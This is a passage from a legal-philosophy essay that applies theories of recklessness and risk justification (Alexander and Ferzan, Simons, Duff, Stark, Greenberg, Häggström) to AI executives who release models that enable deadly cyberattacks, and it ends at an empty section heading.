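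Greenberg has a more damaging objection to practical indifference. Duff distinguishes it from mere inattention, which he treats as negligence. But Greenberg sees no reason to treat inattention as less serious than indifference when a life is at stake and the person could have paid attention. The distinction works best for people who could not have done better, such as the 14-year-old girl of limited intelligence in *Elliott v C* who burned down a shed, and the law can excuse them on other grounds. AI developers employ capable people and work on systems that might kill thousands, so if Greenberg is right, nearly all their serious oversights would count as indifference, and Duff's test would rarely distinguish reckless developers from negligent ones.

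Ferzan proposes adding a new mental state to the Model Penal Code. It has two parts, a conscious decision to do something dangerous and a preconscious appreciation of the exact risk. Something is preconscious if a person is not thinking of it but would think of it immediately if she paused. The driver at the red light is not thinking of pedestrians, but if a passenger asked her what was so dangerous, she would say at once that she might hit somebody.

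### Red and Green

By 2009 Ferzan had moved on to a more radical theory, which she and Larry Alexander, another criminal-law theorist, set out in *Crime and Culpability*, with contributions from Stephen Morse. Simons reviewed the book at length in *Retributivism Refined*. Alexander and Ferzan would replace all the mental states in criminal law with a single rule against taking risks that one's reasons do not justify. They measure each risk by the risk-taker's own estimate. They would not punish negligence, because they think someone who has not noticed a risk has no control over whether she notices it.

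Anyone who holds a view this strict needs a broad account of what counts as being aware of a risk, because many people commit crimes on impulse, with only a dim sense of what might happen. Simons points out that even a man who has carefully planned a murder might, as he pulls the trigger, be thinking only about how powerful he feels. Alexander and Ferzan therefore allow preconscious awareness of the specific risk to count as recklessness. They argue that when the driver thinks "this is dangerous", she must mean something by it, and that whatever she means is part of her choice.

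Simons calls this driver Red and compares her with a driver called Green, who looks away from the motorway for a couple of seconds to put on a Green Day CD. Green is not thinking about danger, but if he had paused, he too would have seen immediately that he might hit someone. If that is all preconscious awareness requires, then Green is as aware as Red, and Alexander and Ferzan's account includes the ordinary negligence they meant to exclude.

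They would probably reply that Red, unlike Green, consciously thought that she was doing something dangerous. Simons answers by varying what the drivers think. Red might think "I shouldn't do this" only because she knows that running a light is against the rules. Or she might see a pedestrian and feel uneasy without thinking of danger. Green might feel just as uneasy as he reaches for the CD. All these drivers have some notice that they ought to be more careful, and Simons sees no principled way to convict some and acquit the rest. He adds that the argument about control applies to Red too, because if Green cannot help failing to notice that there is a risk, then Red cannot help failing to notice which risk it is.

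This is a little unfair to Alexander and Ferzan. Red knows that what she is doing is dangerous, which is a reason to stop, and she can act on that reason without knowing anything more. Green, at least when he feels no unease, knows of no such reason. The intermediate cases show that the line between Red and Green is blurred, but many useful legal lines are blurred too.

Simons's other criticism is harder to answer. Even if Red is reckless, someone has to decide what she was reckless about. Simons says that Alexander and Ferzan would settle this by asking what she would have said, if she were honest, about why running the light was dangerous. She would deserve a very heavy punishment if her vague feeling came from a preconscious belief that she would probably kill a pedestrian, but a light one if it came from a belief that she would run into a parked car. Simons doubts that there is always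 a fact about which belief produced the feeling, even though her punishment could range from a fine to life in prison depending on the answer.

Simons would rather ask whether the driver had the capacity, given what she did notice, to bring the rest to mind, draw the obvious inference or look into it further, and how badly she failed. His reasonable person has the defendant's actual beliefs, together with the powers of perception, reasoning and investigation that the community can fairly expect of someone in her position. On this approach, recklessness and negligence differ in degree. Simons accepts that many failures of attention are not serious enough to be crimes.

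The problem of which harm a person foresaw is worse for developers than for drivers. Red could recognize the danger with a second's thought, because she has known since she learned to drive what happens at red lights. An executive could think for a month about how ten capabilities might combine and still not know, because she would have to run tests to find out. She therefore cannot be preconsciously aware of a dangerous combination that nobody has discovered, but she might be preconsciously aware of the harm. If a colleague asked what she was afraid of, she might say straight away that someone could use the model to kill a lot of people, but be unable to explain how.

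### Two probabilities that must interact

Among these writers, Simons comes closest to the problem of combined capabilities, in an example in his review and in footnote 36, which accompanies it. He supposes that Red puts the chance of hitting a pedestrian at 10%, and the chance that a pedestrian she hits will be seriously injured at 20%. Her chance of seriously injuring somebody is therefore 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, or 2%. But many people are bad at probability, and Red might add the two figures and get 30%. If punishment depends on the risk she thought she was taking, she should be punished far more for adding than for multiplying, although she drove in the same way and held the same beliefs about each stage.

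In the footnote, Simons suggests Alexander and Ferzan might reply that only the final figure matters, however confused the reasoning behind it. But Red may not have a final figure. She may vaguely recognise that the two chances must interact without ever working out the combined chance. Simons asks whether courts, if they can ask what she means when she thinks "this is dangerous", should also find out what she means when she thinks that the chances interact. He does not answer the question.

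An executive with component test results could be in much the same position. She knows each result and knows that they bear on one another, but she has not put them together. The analogy is not perfect, partly because the error can go the other way. By adding, Red made the risk look fifteen times larger than it was, whereas the manager in the three-stage example added up the gains and made the danger look far too small. A court that relied on people's own figures would treat Red too harshly and the manager too leniently for the same mistake. Red also needs only a rule she could have learned at school, but the executive cannot simply multiply, because she does not know how far success at one stage depends on success at another.

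An executive who realises that the results must interact also realises that she cannot tell from the separate figures how dangerous the whole system is, so she cannot sincerely offer those figures as her estimate of the danger. If she also thinks the true figure could well be high, she is conscious of a substantial risk, on the view Simons tentatively put forward in his earlier essay. If she has never considered whether the true figure might be high, realising that the results interact is not enough to make her reckless, though it should have prompted her to find out.

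### Whether the belief must be reasonable

A person can also believe in a risk for bad reasons. Stark (2019), in *The Reasonableness in Recklessness*, argues that a defendant should normally count as reckless only if it was reasonable for her to believe she was exposing others to the risk. He borrows Paul Robinson's example of a law professor who is due to take his children to a conference in Tel Aviv. The professor has seen television reports of violence and believes the trip will put them in serious danger, but he wants to attend and takes them anyway. The violence turns out to be confined to Ramallah, and the children were never at risk. If his belief is all that matters, he is guilty of reckless endangerment.

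Stark would first ask whether a person of ordinary intelligence, with a basic knowledge of the world, might have formed the belief. He thinks most defendants would easily meet this requirement. The professor's case is difficult even for Stark, because the answer depends partly on how well people know the geography of Israel.

Stark does not require that anybody was actually in danger for someone to be reckless. In the English case of *Parker*, a lodger set fire to a sofa in a semi-detached house, hoping that the council would have to rehouse his landlady. The neighbours were out. Stark assumes for the sake of argument that Parker thought they might be at home, and concludes that he was reckless about their lives, because that belief was reasonable and only luck kept them out of the fire. A developer could be reckless in the same way about a release that happened to hurt no one.

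People who unreasonably overestimate a risk can still be reckless. Stark would judge them by the lower risk they could reasonably have believed in. In one of his examples, a driver speeds past a school at 50 miles an hour in a 30 zone. She thinks it is break time and that she may well kill somebody, but the children are obviously in class. She is still reckless if the smaller risk that remained was also unjustifiable. By the same reasoning, an executive who unreasonably believes that a customer-service chatbot will launch nuclear missiles is not reckless about nuclear war. If the chatbot also gives out dangerous medical advice, and he has good evidence of this, he may well be reckless about that.

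A belief can be reasonable without being specific. A caretaker who finds unmarked drums from a chemical works behind a school can reasonably believe that they are dangerous without knowing whether they will burn, leak or explode. AISI has shown that scores on separate component tests are poor predictors of performance on whole attacks, so developers have similar grounds to believe that a model that does well on component tests is dangerous, even if they don't know how. Greenberg and Stark both say that the belief need not be at the front of the defendant's mind when she acts.

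Greenberg illustrates his view that awareness should be the dividing line by comparing a man who breaks a window while showing off a martial-arts move to his friends with a woman who cuts down a tree and fails to notice that it will fall on her neighbour's window. Both should have stopped, but the woman could have done so only by first becoming aware of the risk. The man was already aware that he might break the window, which gave him an extra opportunity to respond, and he is more to blame because he wasted it.

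Greenberg does not say how much a person must be aware of to have this extra opportunity, but his reasoning seems to extend to an executive who knows only that a release is dangerous. She can postpone it, restrict access or order an end-to-end test without knowing what the model would do. She cannot repair the particular weakness, as she could if she knew what it was, but she probably has many more ways to respond than someone who foresaw nothing.

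### Three developers

None of these theorists wrote about AI, so what follows extends their views to a new case. Suppose three companies release equally capable models. All three ran the same component tests, with acceptable results, and none ran an end-to-end test. In each company, one executive decides alone to release the model, for reasons too weak to justify a serious risk to life. In each case, a user with no technical skill then gets the model to shut down a hospital's network, and several patients die.

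Nora realised that the model's ability to find flaws in software, its ability to exploit them and its persistence would together let an amateur attack a hospital. Una believed that the model as a whole was dangerous but could not say how. Colin read the results for each component carefully and sincerely concluded that the model was safe.

| Theory | Nora, who foresaw the combination | Una, who could not name it | Colin, who inferred safety |
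|---|---|---|---|
| *Opaque Recklessness* | Reckless | Opaquely reckless, but only if she preconsciously appreciated the exact risk | Neither |
| Alexander and Ferzan | Reckless | Reckless about whatever harm she would have named if asked | Not culpable |
| Duff | Reckless | Reckless | Reckless if his belief was unreasonable and showed indifference |
| Simons | Reckless | Possibly punishable for failing to work out what worried her | Possibly punishable if his inference was grossly unreasonable |
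| Stark | Reckless | Reckless if her belief was reasonable | Negligent at most |
| Greenberg | Reckless | Probably reckless | Negligent at most |

Nora is reckless on every theory. The mental element of manslaughter concerns the death, not the method, so she would be reckless about death even if the user had poisoned a reservoir instead, although whether she caused that death is a separate question.

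The same point applies to Una. Suppose that, when she approved the release, she thought people might well die but had no idea how. She is then opaque only about the method. She is reckless about death itself in the ordinary sense, so convicting her requires neither a new mental state nor a theory of the preconscious. The caretaker who can't be bothered to move the drums is reckless about the children's lives for the same reason.

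But Una might have felt only that releasing the model was a mistake. Even on reflection, she might not have been able to say whether she feared deaths, lawsuits or bad headlines. This would be a true case of opaque recklessness, and Simons's criticism fully applies to it. There may be no fact about which harm she had in mind, so a court that convicted her of manslaughter would be relying on what happened afterwards. Ferzan's new mental state does not solve the problem, because it requires a preconscious appreciation of the exact risk, which Una lacks. Duff could still call her indifferent, and Simons could still blame her for not following up her worry. Those are good reasons to criticise her, but not to treat her as someone who knew she was risking lives.

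Colin is the most troubling of the three, because he may have been the most careless. Simons discusses a similar mistake, adapted from an example in Alexander and Ferzan's book. In the original, a couple, Sam and Ruth, leave their small child in a bath with the water running while they greet important dinner guests, and forget about the child, "with tragic consequences". In Simons's version, they remember the child but reassure each other that they would hear a splash or a scream if anything went wrong. They reach this grossly unreasonable conclusion because they are preoccupied with their social standing. Alexander and Ferzan would have to say that Sam and Ruth are not culpable, since they did not consciously choose to make a bad inference. Simons thinks this test is far too demanding, because people would be culpable only if they were aware of every flaw in their own reasoning.

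Colin relied on the component tests much as Sam and Ruth relied on the silence upstairs. In both cases the evidence was real, but it was evidence of the wrong thing. Unlike the silence, passing a test is at least some sign of safety, and an intelligent person who knew little about AI evaluations might have reasoned as Colin did. An executive at a large AI developer has much less excuse. If Colin knew that no one had tested the whole system, and had read how often separate scores mislead, his mistake might be bad enough to count as criminal negligence.

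It is still hard to call Colin reckless. He might not have been reckless even under the *Caldwell* test, which, as Duff explains, apparently did not cover people who thought about a risk and wrongly decided that there was none. Duff would sometimes count acting on an unreasonable belief in safety as recklessness. But this would put Colin in the same category as Nora, and Greenberg's argument gives a good reason to keep them apart, since Nora had already discovered the danger and Colin had only had an opportunity to do so.

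But a slightly less confident Colin would be reckless. Shimmen, the martial artist in Greenberg's comparison, was an expert in a Korean art of self-defence. He was demonstrating a kick that was meant to stop just short of a shop window, but he broke the window. He said that he had aimed to miss by two inches instead of two millimetres and had "eliminated as much risk as possible". Duff points out that Shimmen therefore believed some risk remained, and that showing off doesn't justify even a slight risk to someone else's window. An executive who says that the tests have reduced the danger as far as possible also admits that some risk remains. If he thinks the remaining danger is serious, he is in Una's position rather than Colin's. If he thinks it is negligible, he is like the people who underestimate risks, whom Stark would treat as negligent at most.

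On this analysis, Una may go to prison for manslaughter because she worried, while Colin faces a lesser charge or none because he did not. This difference is defensible, though many people will find it perverse, because Una's worry was information she could have used. She is guilty because she released the model despite it, and she would not be guilty if she had acted on it.

### Whether "AI is risky" is enough

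Many people who build advanced AI systems believe, like Una, that AI is risky, and some say so in public. A defence lawyer would object that if this belief supplied the awareness needed for recklessness, any developer who held it would meet that requirement with every release. Prosecutors could then use a developer's conference speech to prove awareness.

The objection is correct about the general belief. Every driver knows that driving kills people, and nobody thinks this makes every driver reckless. Duff distinguishes latent knowledge, which a driver has even when she is asleep, from actual knowledge, which she is using to guide what she does. English law once came close to treating latent knowledge as enough. In *Murphy* (1980), a reckless driving case, the Court of Appeal held that a driver need only have known enough about "risks in general" that he would have realised how dangerously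 he was driving if he had drawn on that knowledge. That is hard to reconcile with *R v G*, under which the defendant must be aware of the risk he is actually running. Stark similarly argues that someone who sits at her desk thinking about how gas appliances might kill people is not endangering anybody, and becomes reckless only if she believes that she is doing the dangerous thing.

An executive's belief must therefore be about the specific release, including its safeguards and likely users, and about the sort of harm the offence covers. A fear that the model will embarrass the company or put translators out of work does not help a prosecutor prove recklessness about death. The executive must also think the harm is likely enough to count as a substantial risk, rather than a possibility that nobody can rule out.

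These conditions do not require her to know how the harm would come about. A drug company's managers know that any new drug may have side effects that the trials missed, and this general knowledge does not make them reckless when they sell one. But suppose that four healthy volunteers died during a trial and nobody can work out why. The managers may have no reliable estimate of the risk to patients, but they know something about this drug that they do not know about others. If they sold it anyway, it would be absurd for them to defend themselves by saying that all drugs are risky.

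One way to tell the two kinds of belief apart is to ask whether the executive would be just as worried about any other model. If she had the same worries about last year's release, which did no harm, and would have them about next year's, she has an opinion about the industry. Her belief is about this model if she was content to release last year's but thinks this one could kill people, because it keeps doing things in testing that her engineers cannot explain.

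Companies sometimes express these more specific beliefs in public. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. The statement concerned one model and one category of danger, though it did not identify any particular attack. Such a statement is some evidence of what a company believed was possible, but it does not show that anyone there thought serious harm was likely after safeguards, let alone that releasing the model was unjustified. Still, a company that had said this about its own model could not easily claim later that it had known only that AI is risky.

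## Weighing all the risks of a release together

Even if an executive knew that a release was dangerous, prosecutors must show that the risk was unjustifiable, which means weighing it against the reasons for the release. A release may have many risks and only one main benefit, so the jury's conclusion can depend on whether it considers the risks one at a time or together.

### Risks against reasons

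Alexander and Ferzan, who would replace every mental state in criminal law with a single rule, give the simplest account of this comparison. As Simons presents their formula, a person should act only if the interests she is trying to advance outweigh her estimate of the risks to other people. She multiplies each possible harm by its estimated probability and adds the results, and she must discount the benefits in the same way. A developer who sees a 1% chance that a model will lead to a cure for a disease may count only a hundredth of the cure's value.

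Under this formula, no risk is too small to count. Simons imagines Franklin, who strolls through a crowd purely because he hopes that somebody will bump into him and get hurt. The chance of an injury is minute, but Franklin has no good reason for taking it, so the formula makes his stroll a crime. According to Simons, Alexander (2000) had already argued in *Insufficient concern* that imposing even a tiny risk can be reckless if it is unjustifiable enough, using the example of a Russian roulette machine with an extremely low chance of killing its unwilling victim.

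The Model Penal Code requires a risk to be both substantial and unjustifiable, but the two requirements may be connected. According to a footnote in the official commentary, "less substantial risks" might suffice when there is no pretence of a justification. Simons suggests that legislators could delete the word "substantial" and leave the jury to judge whether taking the risk was justified. A developer could then no longer win just by showing that the chance of disaster was low, and would also have to explain why it took the risk.

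Deleting the word would let jurors who thought the product worthless treat every release as a crime, since any widely used model might contribute to somebody's death. The main protection left would be the requirement of gross deviation, which Alexander and Ferzan keep because they don't want to punish people whose reasons almost justify the risks they take.

### Whose figures count

Under Alexander and Ferzan's theory, a jury assesses recklessness using the actor's own beliefs about probabilities, but not the actor's values. Simons illustrates this with another version of the couple who left their child in the bath. This time Sam and Ruth remember the child, believe there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of drowning, and decide that uninterrupted socialising is worth the risk. The jury must use that figure if they sincerely believe it, but can ignore their opinion that the party was worth the risk.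 Similarly, a jury would have to use an executive's honest estimate of the chance that a release would cause deaths, but could ignore her view of how many deaths a better chatbot was worth.

A defendant may count good reasons that did not motivate her. Alexander and Ferzan's sample jury instruction includes any justifying reason the actor knew about. An executive who released a medical model mainly to beat a rival could still rely on the benefit to patients, if she knew about it.

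Courts often treat the probability of harm as objective. Texas prosecuted Sharan Ann Williams after her two children died in a fire. She had left them with her boyfriend in a house without utilities, where he often used candles for light. A jury found her reckless, but the state's highest criminal court ordered an acquittal and said that jurors must measure the probability and size of the potential harm objectively.

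Many theorists think it makes no sense to ask jurors how probable a harm was. If jurors took every fact into account, they would always put the probability at 1 or 0, because the harm either would happen or wouldn't. If they asked what a reasonable person would have thought, somebody would have to decide how much that person knew. Johnson, in *Knowledge, Risk, and Wrongdoing*, bases a solution on the wording of the Model Penal Code. Jurors must assess the risk in light of the circumstances "known to" the actor, whereas other sections refer to circumstances "as he believes them to be". A person can know only what is true, and only if he has good grounds for believing it. Johnson concludes that jurors should calculate the probability from the facts the defendant knew, ignoring his mistaken beliefs and any facts he had not discovered. Judges do much the same when they decide whether a police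 officer had probable cause for a search.

The two approaches give different results for the manager in the three-stage example, who knew the figure for every stage but added the gains and put the danger at 0.009. Alexander and Ferzan would judge him by his own estimate of 0.009. Johnson would have the jury combine the figures correctly, which gives 0.125, provided the manager knew that the stages were independent. Johnson's figure is surely the better measure of whether the release was justifiable. But it does not prove that the manager was aware of a risk that large, and Johnson accepts that culpability is a separate matter.

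A developer that runs few tests knows few dangerous facts, but it also knows which tests nobody ran. A jury could take this into account, so Johnson's approach may not favour such a developer as much as it seems to.

### One benefit and four harms

Suppose a release has an expected benefit of 10 and four expected harms of 4 each, from fraud, leaks of personal data, damage to companies' computers, and deaths when attacks reach hospitals. The figures are all in the same units and already account for probability. A different team reviews each harm, compares its 4 with the benefit of 10, and recommends release.

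The total harm is 16 and the benefit is 10, so the release does more harm than good. No team made a mistake about its own subject, but together the teams counted the same benefit four times when weighing it against the harms, as if it were worth 40.

Looking only at the worst category is not a way to weigh all the risks of a release together. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström describes such a rule in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from 2023, OpenAI rated a model from Low to Critical in each of four categories and took the highest rating as the overall risk, so a model with four Medium ratings had the same overall risk as a model with one Medium and three Lows. The rule makes sense for choosing safeguards, since the worst category probably needs the strongest ones, but it is a poor way to decide whether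 all the remaining risks together are worth taking.

Adding the figures can also be a mistake. If the fraud team and the data team both counted the same stolen bank details, the total is too high. And if each harm came from a separate feature that had its own benefit of 10 and could be switched off by the developer, it would be right to judge the features one at a time. The four teams were wrong to judge the harms separately because they were all relying on the same benefit.

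Alexander and Ferzan call their method of adding risks "holistic". Simons thinks "aggregate" would be more accurate, because philosophers use "holism" for the idea that no fixed formula can build the whole from its parts. The distinction matters for combined-capability risk. Suppose each of the four harms were only 2, making a total of 8, and the release seemed justified. If the same capabilities together enabled an attack with an expected harm of 5 that no team had considered, the true total would be 13. Adding the teams' figures would not reveal the missing 5. The developer has to look for harms that arise from the combination before it adds up the risks.

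Ferzan (2007), in *Holistic Culpability*, uses "holistic" in another way. She argues that a culpable choice has several aspects and that people consider more than one of them when assessing culpability. Her argument concerns a single choice rather than a list of risks, but it fits a release well because the executive made one choice to release one model, however many teams prepared the decision.

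Even a release that does more good than harm may be hard to justify if a safer version was available. Suppose better safeguards reduce the total harm of a general release from 16 to 9, but the developer could instead release the system only to vetted users.

| Decision | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vetted users only | 7 | 2 | +5 |
| General release with better safeguards | 10 | 9 | +1 |

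The general release is slightly better than no release, but compared with limited access it adds 3 units of benefit and 7 of harm. American civil courts have a well-known test for negligence, devised by Judge Learned Hand, that makes this kind of marginal comparison. It weighs the burden of a further precaution against the harm that the precaution would prevent.

Alexander and Ferzan are reluctant to require people to choose the least harmful option. They discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill two, or to another where it will kill one. They fear that if the law allowed a bystander to divert it only to the track with one person, the bystander might do nothing and let five die. Simons doubts that this concern belongs in a theory about what people deserve. It also applies only weakly to AI developers, since a company is unlikely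 to abandon a profitable model because it is allowed to sell it only to vetted customers. Still, choosing +1 over +5 might not be a gross deviation, especially if the estimates were rough.

### Why fraud does not count towards manslaughter

The most serious legal objection to a single total is that, under the Model Penal Code, the prosecution must prove the required mental state for each element of an offence. Lawyers call this element analysis, and the Code's drafters adopted it to replace the old search for a general guilty mind. Manslaughter requires recklessness about death, so the jury can't add the other three harms in the example (the fraud, the leaks and the damaged computers) to the risk of death. That risk alone, a harm of 4 against a benefit of 10, looks justified, so the executive might be acquitted of manslaughter even though the release as a whole was indefensible.

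This is partly justified. A manslaughter conviction labels a person as someone who recklessly killed, which would misdescribe an executive whose main fault was enabling credit-card fraud. Other offences may cover the fraud.

But risks of death from different sources add up, because the element is death, regardless of the method. If all four harms in the example were deaths, a jury could weigh the full 16 against the 10. A criminal court may not separate dangers into biology, cybersecurity and so on, even if the developer does. For reckless endangerment, the jury could also add risks of serious injury.

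A prosecutor could also argue that the benefit should count for less. A lorry driver who speeds through villages to bring food to a hungry town can't justify the danger by the value of the food if he knows that most of it is rotten. Similarly, an executive who foresaw 12 units of fraud, leaks and damage should perhaps not be able to justify a risk of death by citing a benefit of 10, because she knew that the release would do more harm than good even if nobody died. A defence lawyer would reply that this is another way of adding all the harms together, which the law doesn't allow, and the arithmetic is indeed the same. But the prosecutor must still prove that there was a substantial risk of death and that the executive was aware of it, so no amount of fraud could make someone guilty of manslaughter if they endangered nobody's life. The argument seems sound, but a court might well reject it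 for fear of convicting people of the wrong crime.

Alexander and Ferzan would avoid the problem by replacing all specific crimes with a single crime of showing insufficient concern for other people's legally protected interests. Simons doubts that this would simplify the law for long, because Alexander and Ferzan accept that legislators should set weights for different interests and reasons, and that judges should use a sentencing matrix. Simons expects the weights and the matrix to develop into something much like the existing codes, with separate rules for attempted murder and for firing a gun recklessly.

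### What the numbers leave out

Simons also objects that the formula treats very different things as amounts on a single scale. Alexander and Ferzan themselves propose that jurors classify an actor's reasons as evil, antisocial, trivial, decent or weighty, and admit that they can't list everything that belongs in each class. The benefit of 10 in the example could stand for a weighty reason to release a model, such as giving hospitals a better diagnostic tool, or a trivial one, such as launching it before a rival's press conference.

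The distribution of the risk also matters. Simons borrows the legal scholar Leo Katz's example of a driver speeding to hospital. Knowingly killing one pedestrian to save five passengers is harder to justify than creating a 20% risk of killing one pedestrian to save one passenger, although the ratio of benefit to harm is five to one in both cases. Alexander and Ferzan recognise a related difficulty. Building a tunnel may be justifiable even though everyone knows that some unidentified workers will probably die, but perhaps not if the drilling is certain to kill Sam, a neighbour with a rare illness who cannot move away.

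A model that exposes millions of people to a small risk is more like the ordinary tunnel. But AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had gained access. A developer with such a finding knows that much of the danger may fall on organisations that can't afford good security, while its customers get most of the benefits.

Simons also stresses consent. In an example from a criminal-law casebook, a man gives his hated aunt a plane ticket in the hope that the plane will crash, though he has no reason to think it less safe than any other. His motive is vile, but she would welcome the ticket, so the gift may be justifiable. People who use an AI model may accept its risks in a similar way. Patients in a hospital that has never bought the model have not accepted those risks, though some might if they expected the model to improve their treatment.

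Häggström points out that the medical rule of informed consent does not transfer easily to large projects. Giving everyone a veto would block any project that affected many people, but without a veto people would lack the right to opt out, which is what makes consent meaningful. He would prefer consent through elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed. Jurors could not wait for such an election, but they could reasonably demand a stronger justification for risks to outsiders than for risks to users.

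None of these objections shows that jurors should not weigh risks against the reasons for taking them. Simons defends this balancing and denies only that it must aim to maximise welfare.

### Small chances of enormous harm

Häggström's essay is about the extreme case, in which a single release might kill everybody. He begins with a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares this with OpenAI's decision to release GPT-5. His essay is dated 6 August 2025, before the model came out. The possible benefits and the possible harm were both far greater than in the taxi, and OpenAI had not asked the people who would share the risk.

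Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström thinks this figure should be taken seriously but does not treat it as decisive. Multiplying a minute probability by a vast harm can lead to absurd conclusions, as in Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. If future generations count, and we cautiously estimate that there will be 10^16 future people, the same one-in-a-million chance comes to 10 billion expected deaths. With more ambitious assumptions about space colonisation, even a probability of 10^-30 can come to trillions of expected deaths. Anyone who took such sums literally could never cross a road, because doing so also has some minute chance of setting off a catastrophe.

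Defenders of AI development reply that the benefits are enormous too. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance that continued AI development causes human extinction, because AI might save humanity from the many other things that threaten to wipe it out. This argument is legitimate under Alexander and Ferzan's formula, provided its supporters discount the benefit of being saved by its probability. If AI carried a 2% risk of extinction but reduced the risk from everything else by 3 percentage points, going ahead would be expected to save lives on balance.

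The reply is much weaker when applied to any single release. Häggström warns that if 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, the next developer will presumably think it acceptable for the next model. After 35 independent releases at 2% each, the chance of extinction would be about 51%. The benefit raises the same problem as in the four-harms example. Aaronson weighs the total promise of AI against its total risk, so a developer that cites the total promise to justify each release in turn is counting it more than once.

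Many people reject Häggström's premise that AI could kill everyone, and a criminal court would probably never have to decide whether it is true. If AI did kill everyone, nobody would be left to hold a trial, and if it did not, prosecutors would have to rely on reckless endangerment. But Häggström's reasoning also applies to smaller disasters. A 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people amounts to 10 expected deaths, and a company would need a very good reason to take that risk.

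The main obstacle to a prosecution is proof. Häggström accepts that nobody has reliable probabilities for these events, and he wants developers to show before deployment that the risk is small. His argument supports regulation better than prosecution, because in a criminal trial the burden of proof falls on the prosecution, and uncertainty about whether the risk was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million would generally help the defendant.

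### Safety cases and the EU Code

Developers can make an overall judgement easier to check by writing a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. The author starts with the main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence and assumptions to each. For the four-harms release, the author would have to claim that the four risks together are acceptable, and a reader would soon notice if nobody had added them up. The author might also claim that the component tests were enough to rule out dangerous combinations, and a reader could then ask for the evidence.

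A safety case can be badly prepared. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but an official review found that the people who prepared it had largely assumed the aircraft was already safe. AI developers face a similar temptation to assume their system is safe, especially if they start writing the safety case after announcing the launch date.

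The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer that signs must assess each systemic risk it has identified as well as the overall systemic risk, and may proceed only if all of them are acceptable. The overall risk could therefore rule out a release even if each of the four risks in the example were acceptable on its own.

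The Code has no formula for combining the risks. Developers choose their own criteria and must explain why they are suitable, so a developer could claim that the overall risk is acceptable simply because each separate risk is. That would be a weak explanation, for the reasons given in the four-harms example. Breaking the Code is not in itself a crime, but a developer that had signed it would find it hard to claim later that nobody had suggested considering the risks together.

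### A decision without reasons

A jury can review a release decision even if the only record of it is one line in the minutes, "Risks reviewed and on balance acceptable." To decide whether the risk was unjustifiable, the jury needs the facts that the executive knew, not her reasoning. It could weigh the test results, the expected benefits and the available alternatives for itself.

Jurors would have little guidance, however. Simons complains that Alexander and Ferzan's sample jury instruction tells jurors to weigh the actor's reasons against the perceived risks without explaining which reasons justify which risks. Jurors who followed it would replace the executive's unexplained balance with one of their own. They could do this confidently for the taxi driver at the drawbridge, because everybody understands what five minutes and four lives are worth. They would find it much harder to compare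 faster medical research with an unusually uncertain risk of cyberattacks. The requirement of gross deviation helps, because jurors only have to decide whether the release was far past the point of being justifiable, not exactly where that point lies.

The missing reasons could hurt either side. In a close case, the prosecution might be unable to rule out that the executive had a good justification which nobody wrote down. But if the danger was plain, minutes with only one line on the decision might suggest that she never tried to justify the risk. Release decisions usually take weeks, so Alexander and Ferzan would also treat her more severely than someone who acted in a hurry. They think a person who has time to reflect and still takes an unjustified risk shows less concern for others.

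Companies may fear that careful records will count against them, as one did against Ford in the controversy over the Pinto. In 1973 Ford staff estimated for federal regulators the costs and benefits of preventing fuel leaks in rollovers. They put the cost at $137 million and the benefit at $49.5 million, valuing each life at $200,000. The estimate covered American cars and light trucks in general, but critics treated it as the calculation behind the Pinto's design, and it has damaged Ford's reputation ever since. A lawyer who remembers that episode might advise an AI developer to write down as little as possible.

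This would be bad advice for a developer with good reasons. The employer in *People v. Reagan* escaped liability because it could point to the steps it had taken. A record showing that executives added up the risks, considered a restricted release and had solid grounds for rejecting it would be useful evidence that they did not act recklessly, even if they turned out to be wrong. Keeping a record would mainly hurt executives who had added up the risks and found they could not be justified.

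### Following industry practice

An executive might also argue that she did what every other developer does. This argument has some force, because the Model Penal Code compares her with a law-abiding person in her situation, and it sounds odd to call a practice a gross deviation if everyone in the industry follows it. Ford's lawyers made a similar argument at the Pinto trial by comparing the car with other small cars of the same year.

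But common behaviour is not necessarily reasonable. Simons criticises Alexander and Ferzan for confusing the two, because their jury instruction refers to what an "ordinary, reasonable, law-abiding actor" would do as if the three words meant the same thing. American civil courts have distinguished common from reasonable behaviour at least since *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

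*The T.J. Hooper* concerned ordinary negligence, so a criminal defendant can fairly argue that falling short along with the rest of her industry is not a gross deviation. The strength of that argument depends on why the industry's practice exists. A practice shared by millions of drivers reflects long experience of what is safe. METR's survey found only twelve AI companies with published safety policies, and those companies compete with one another. If most of them omitted end-to-end tests because the tests delayed launches, the shared practice would show only that they were under the same pressure to launch quickly.

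Industry practice may help an executive more in arguing that she was unaware of the risk. If respected competitors relied on the same tests, it is easier to believe that she, like Colin, sincerely thought the model was safe. Industry practice doesn't help her if her own staff had told her the usual tests would miss the danger.

A related argument is that if one company does not release a dangerous model, another will. Häggström lists this among the reasons AI companies press on despite the risks, and insists that explaining their behaviour does not excuse it. The argument is also weaker than it seems. If a rival would have released an equally dangerous model a month later, the first company brought both the harm and the benefit forward by only a month. So if the harm outweighed the benefit before the rival was considered, it still does.

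## Which decision would be the culpable one

A release is only one of several decisions that can lead to a disaster, and it may not be the most culpable. Suppose Ines runs an AI company and makes all its important decisions herself. In January she tells her engineers to train a model that can find flaws in software, exploit them and work for days without supervision. In March they try it on simulated networks. In April she approves a plan to test only the individual components, and in May she turns down an engineer who wants two weeks for an end-to-end test. She releases the model in June. In August she receives warnings about it and leaves it available. In September a user uses it to shut down a hospital's network, and several patients die.

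### Act and guilty mind at the same moment

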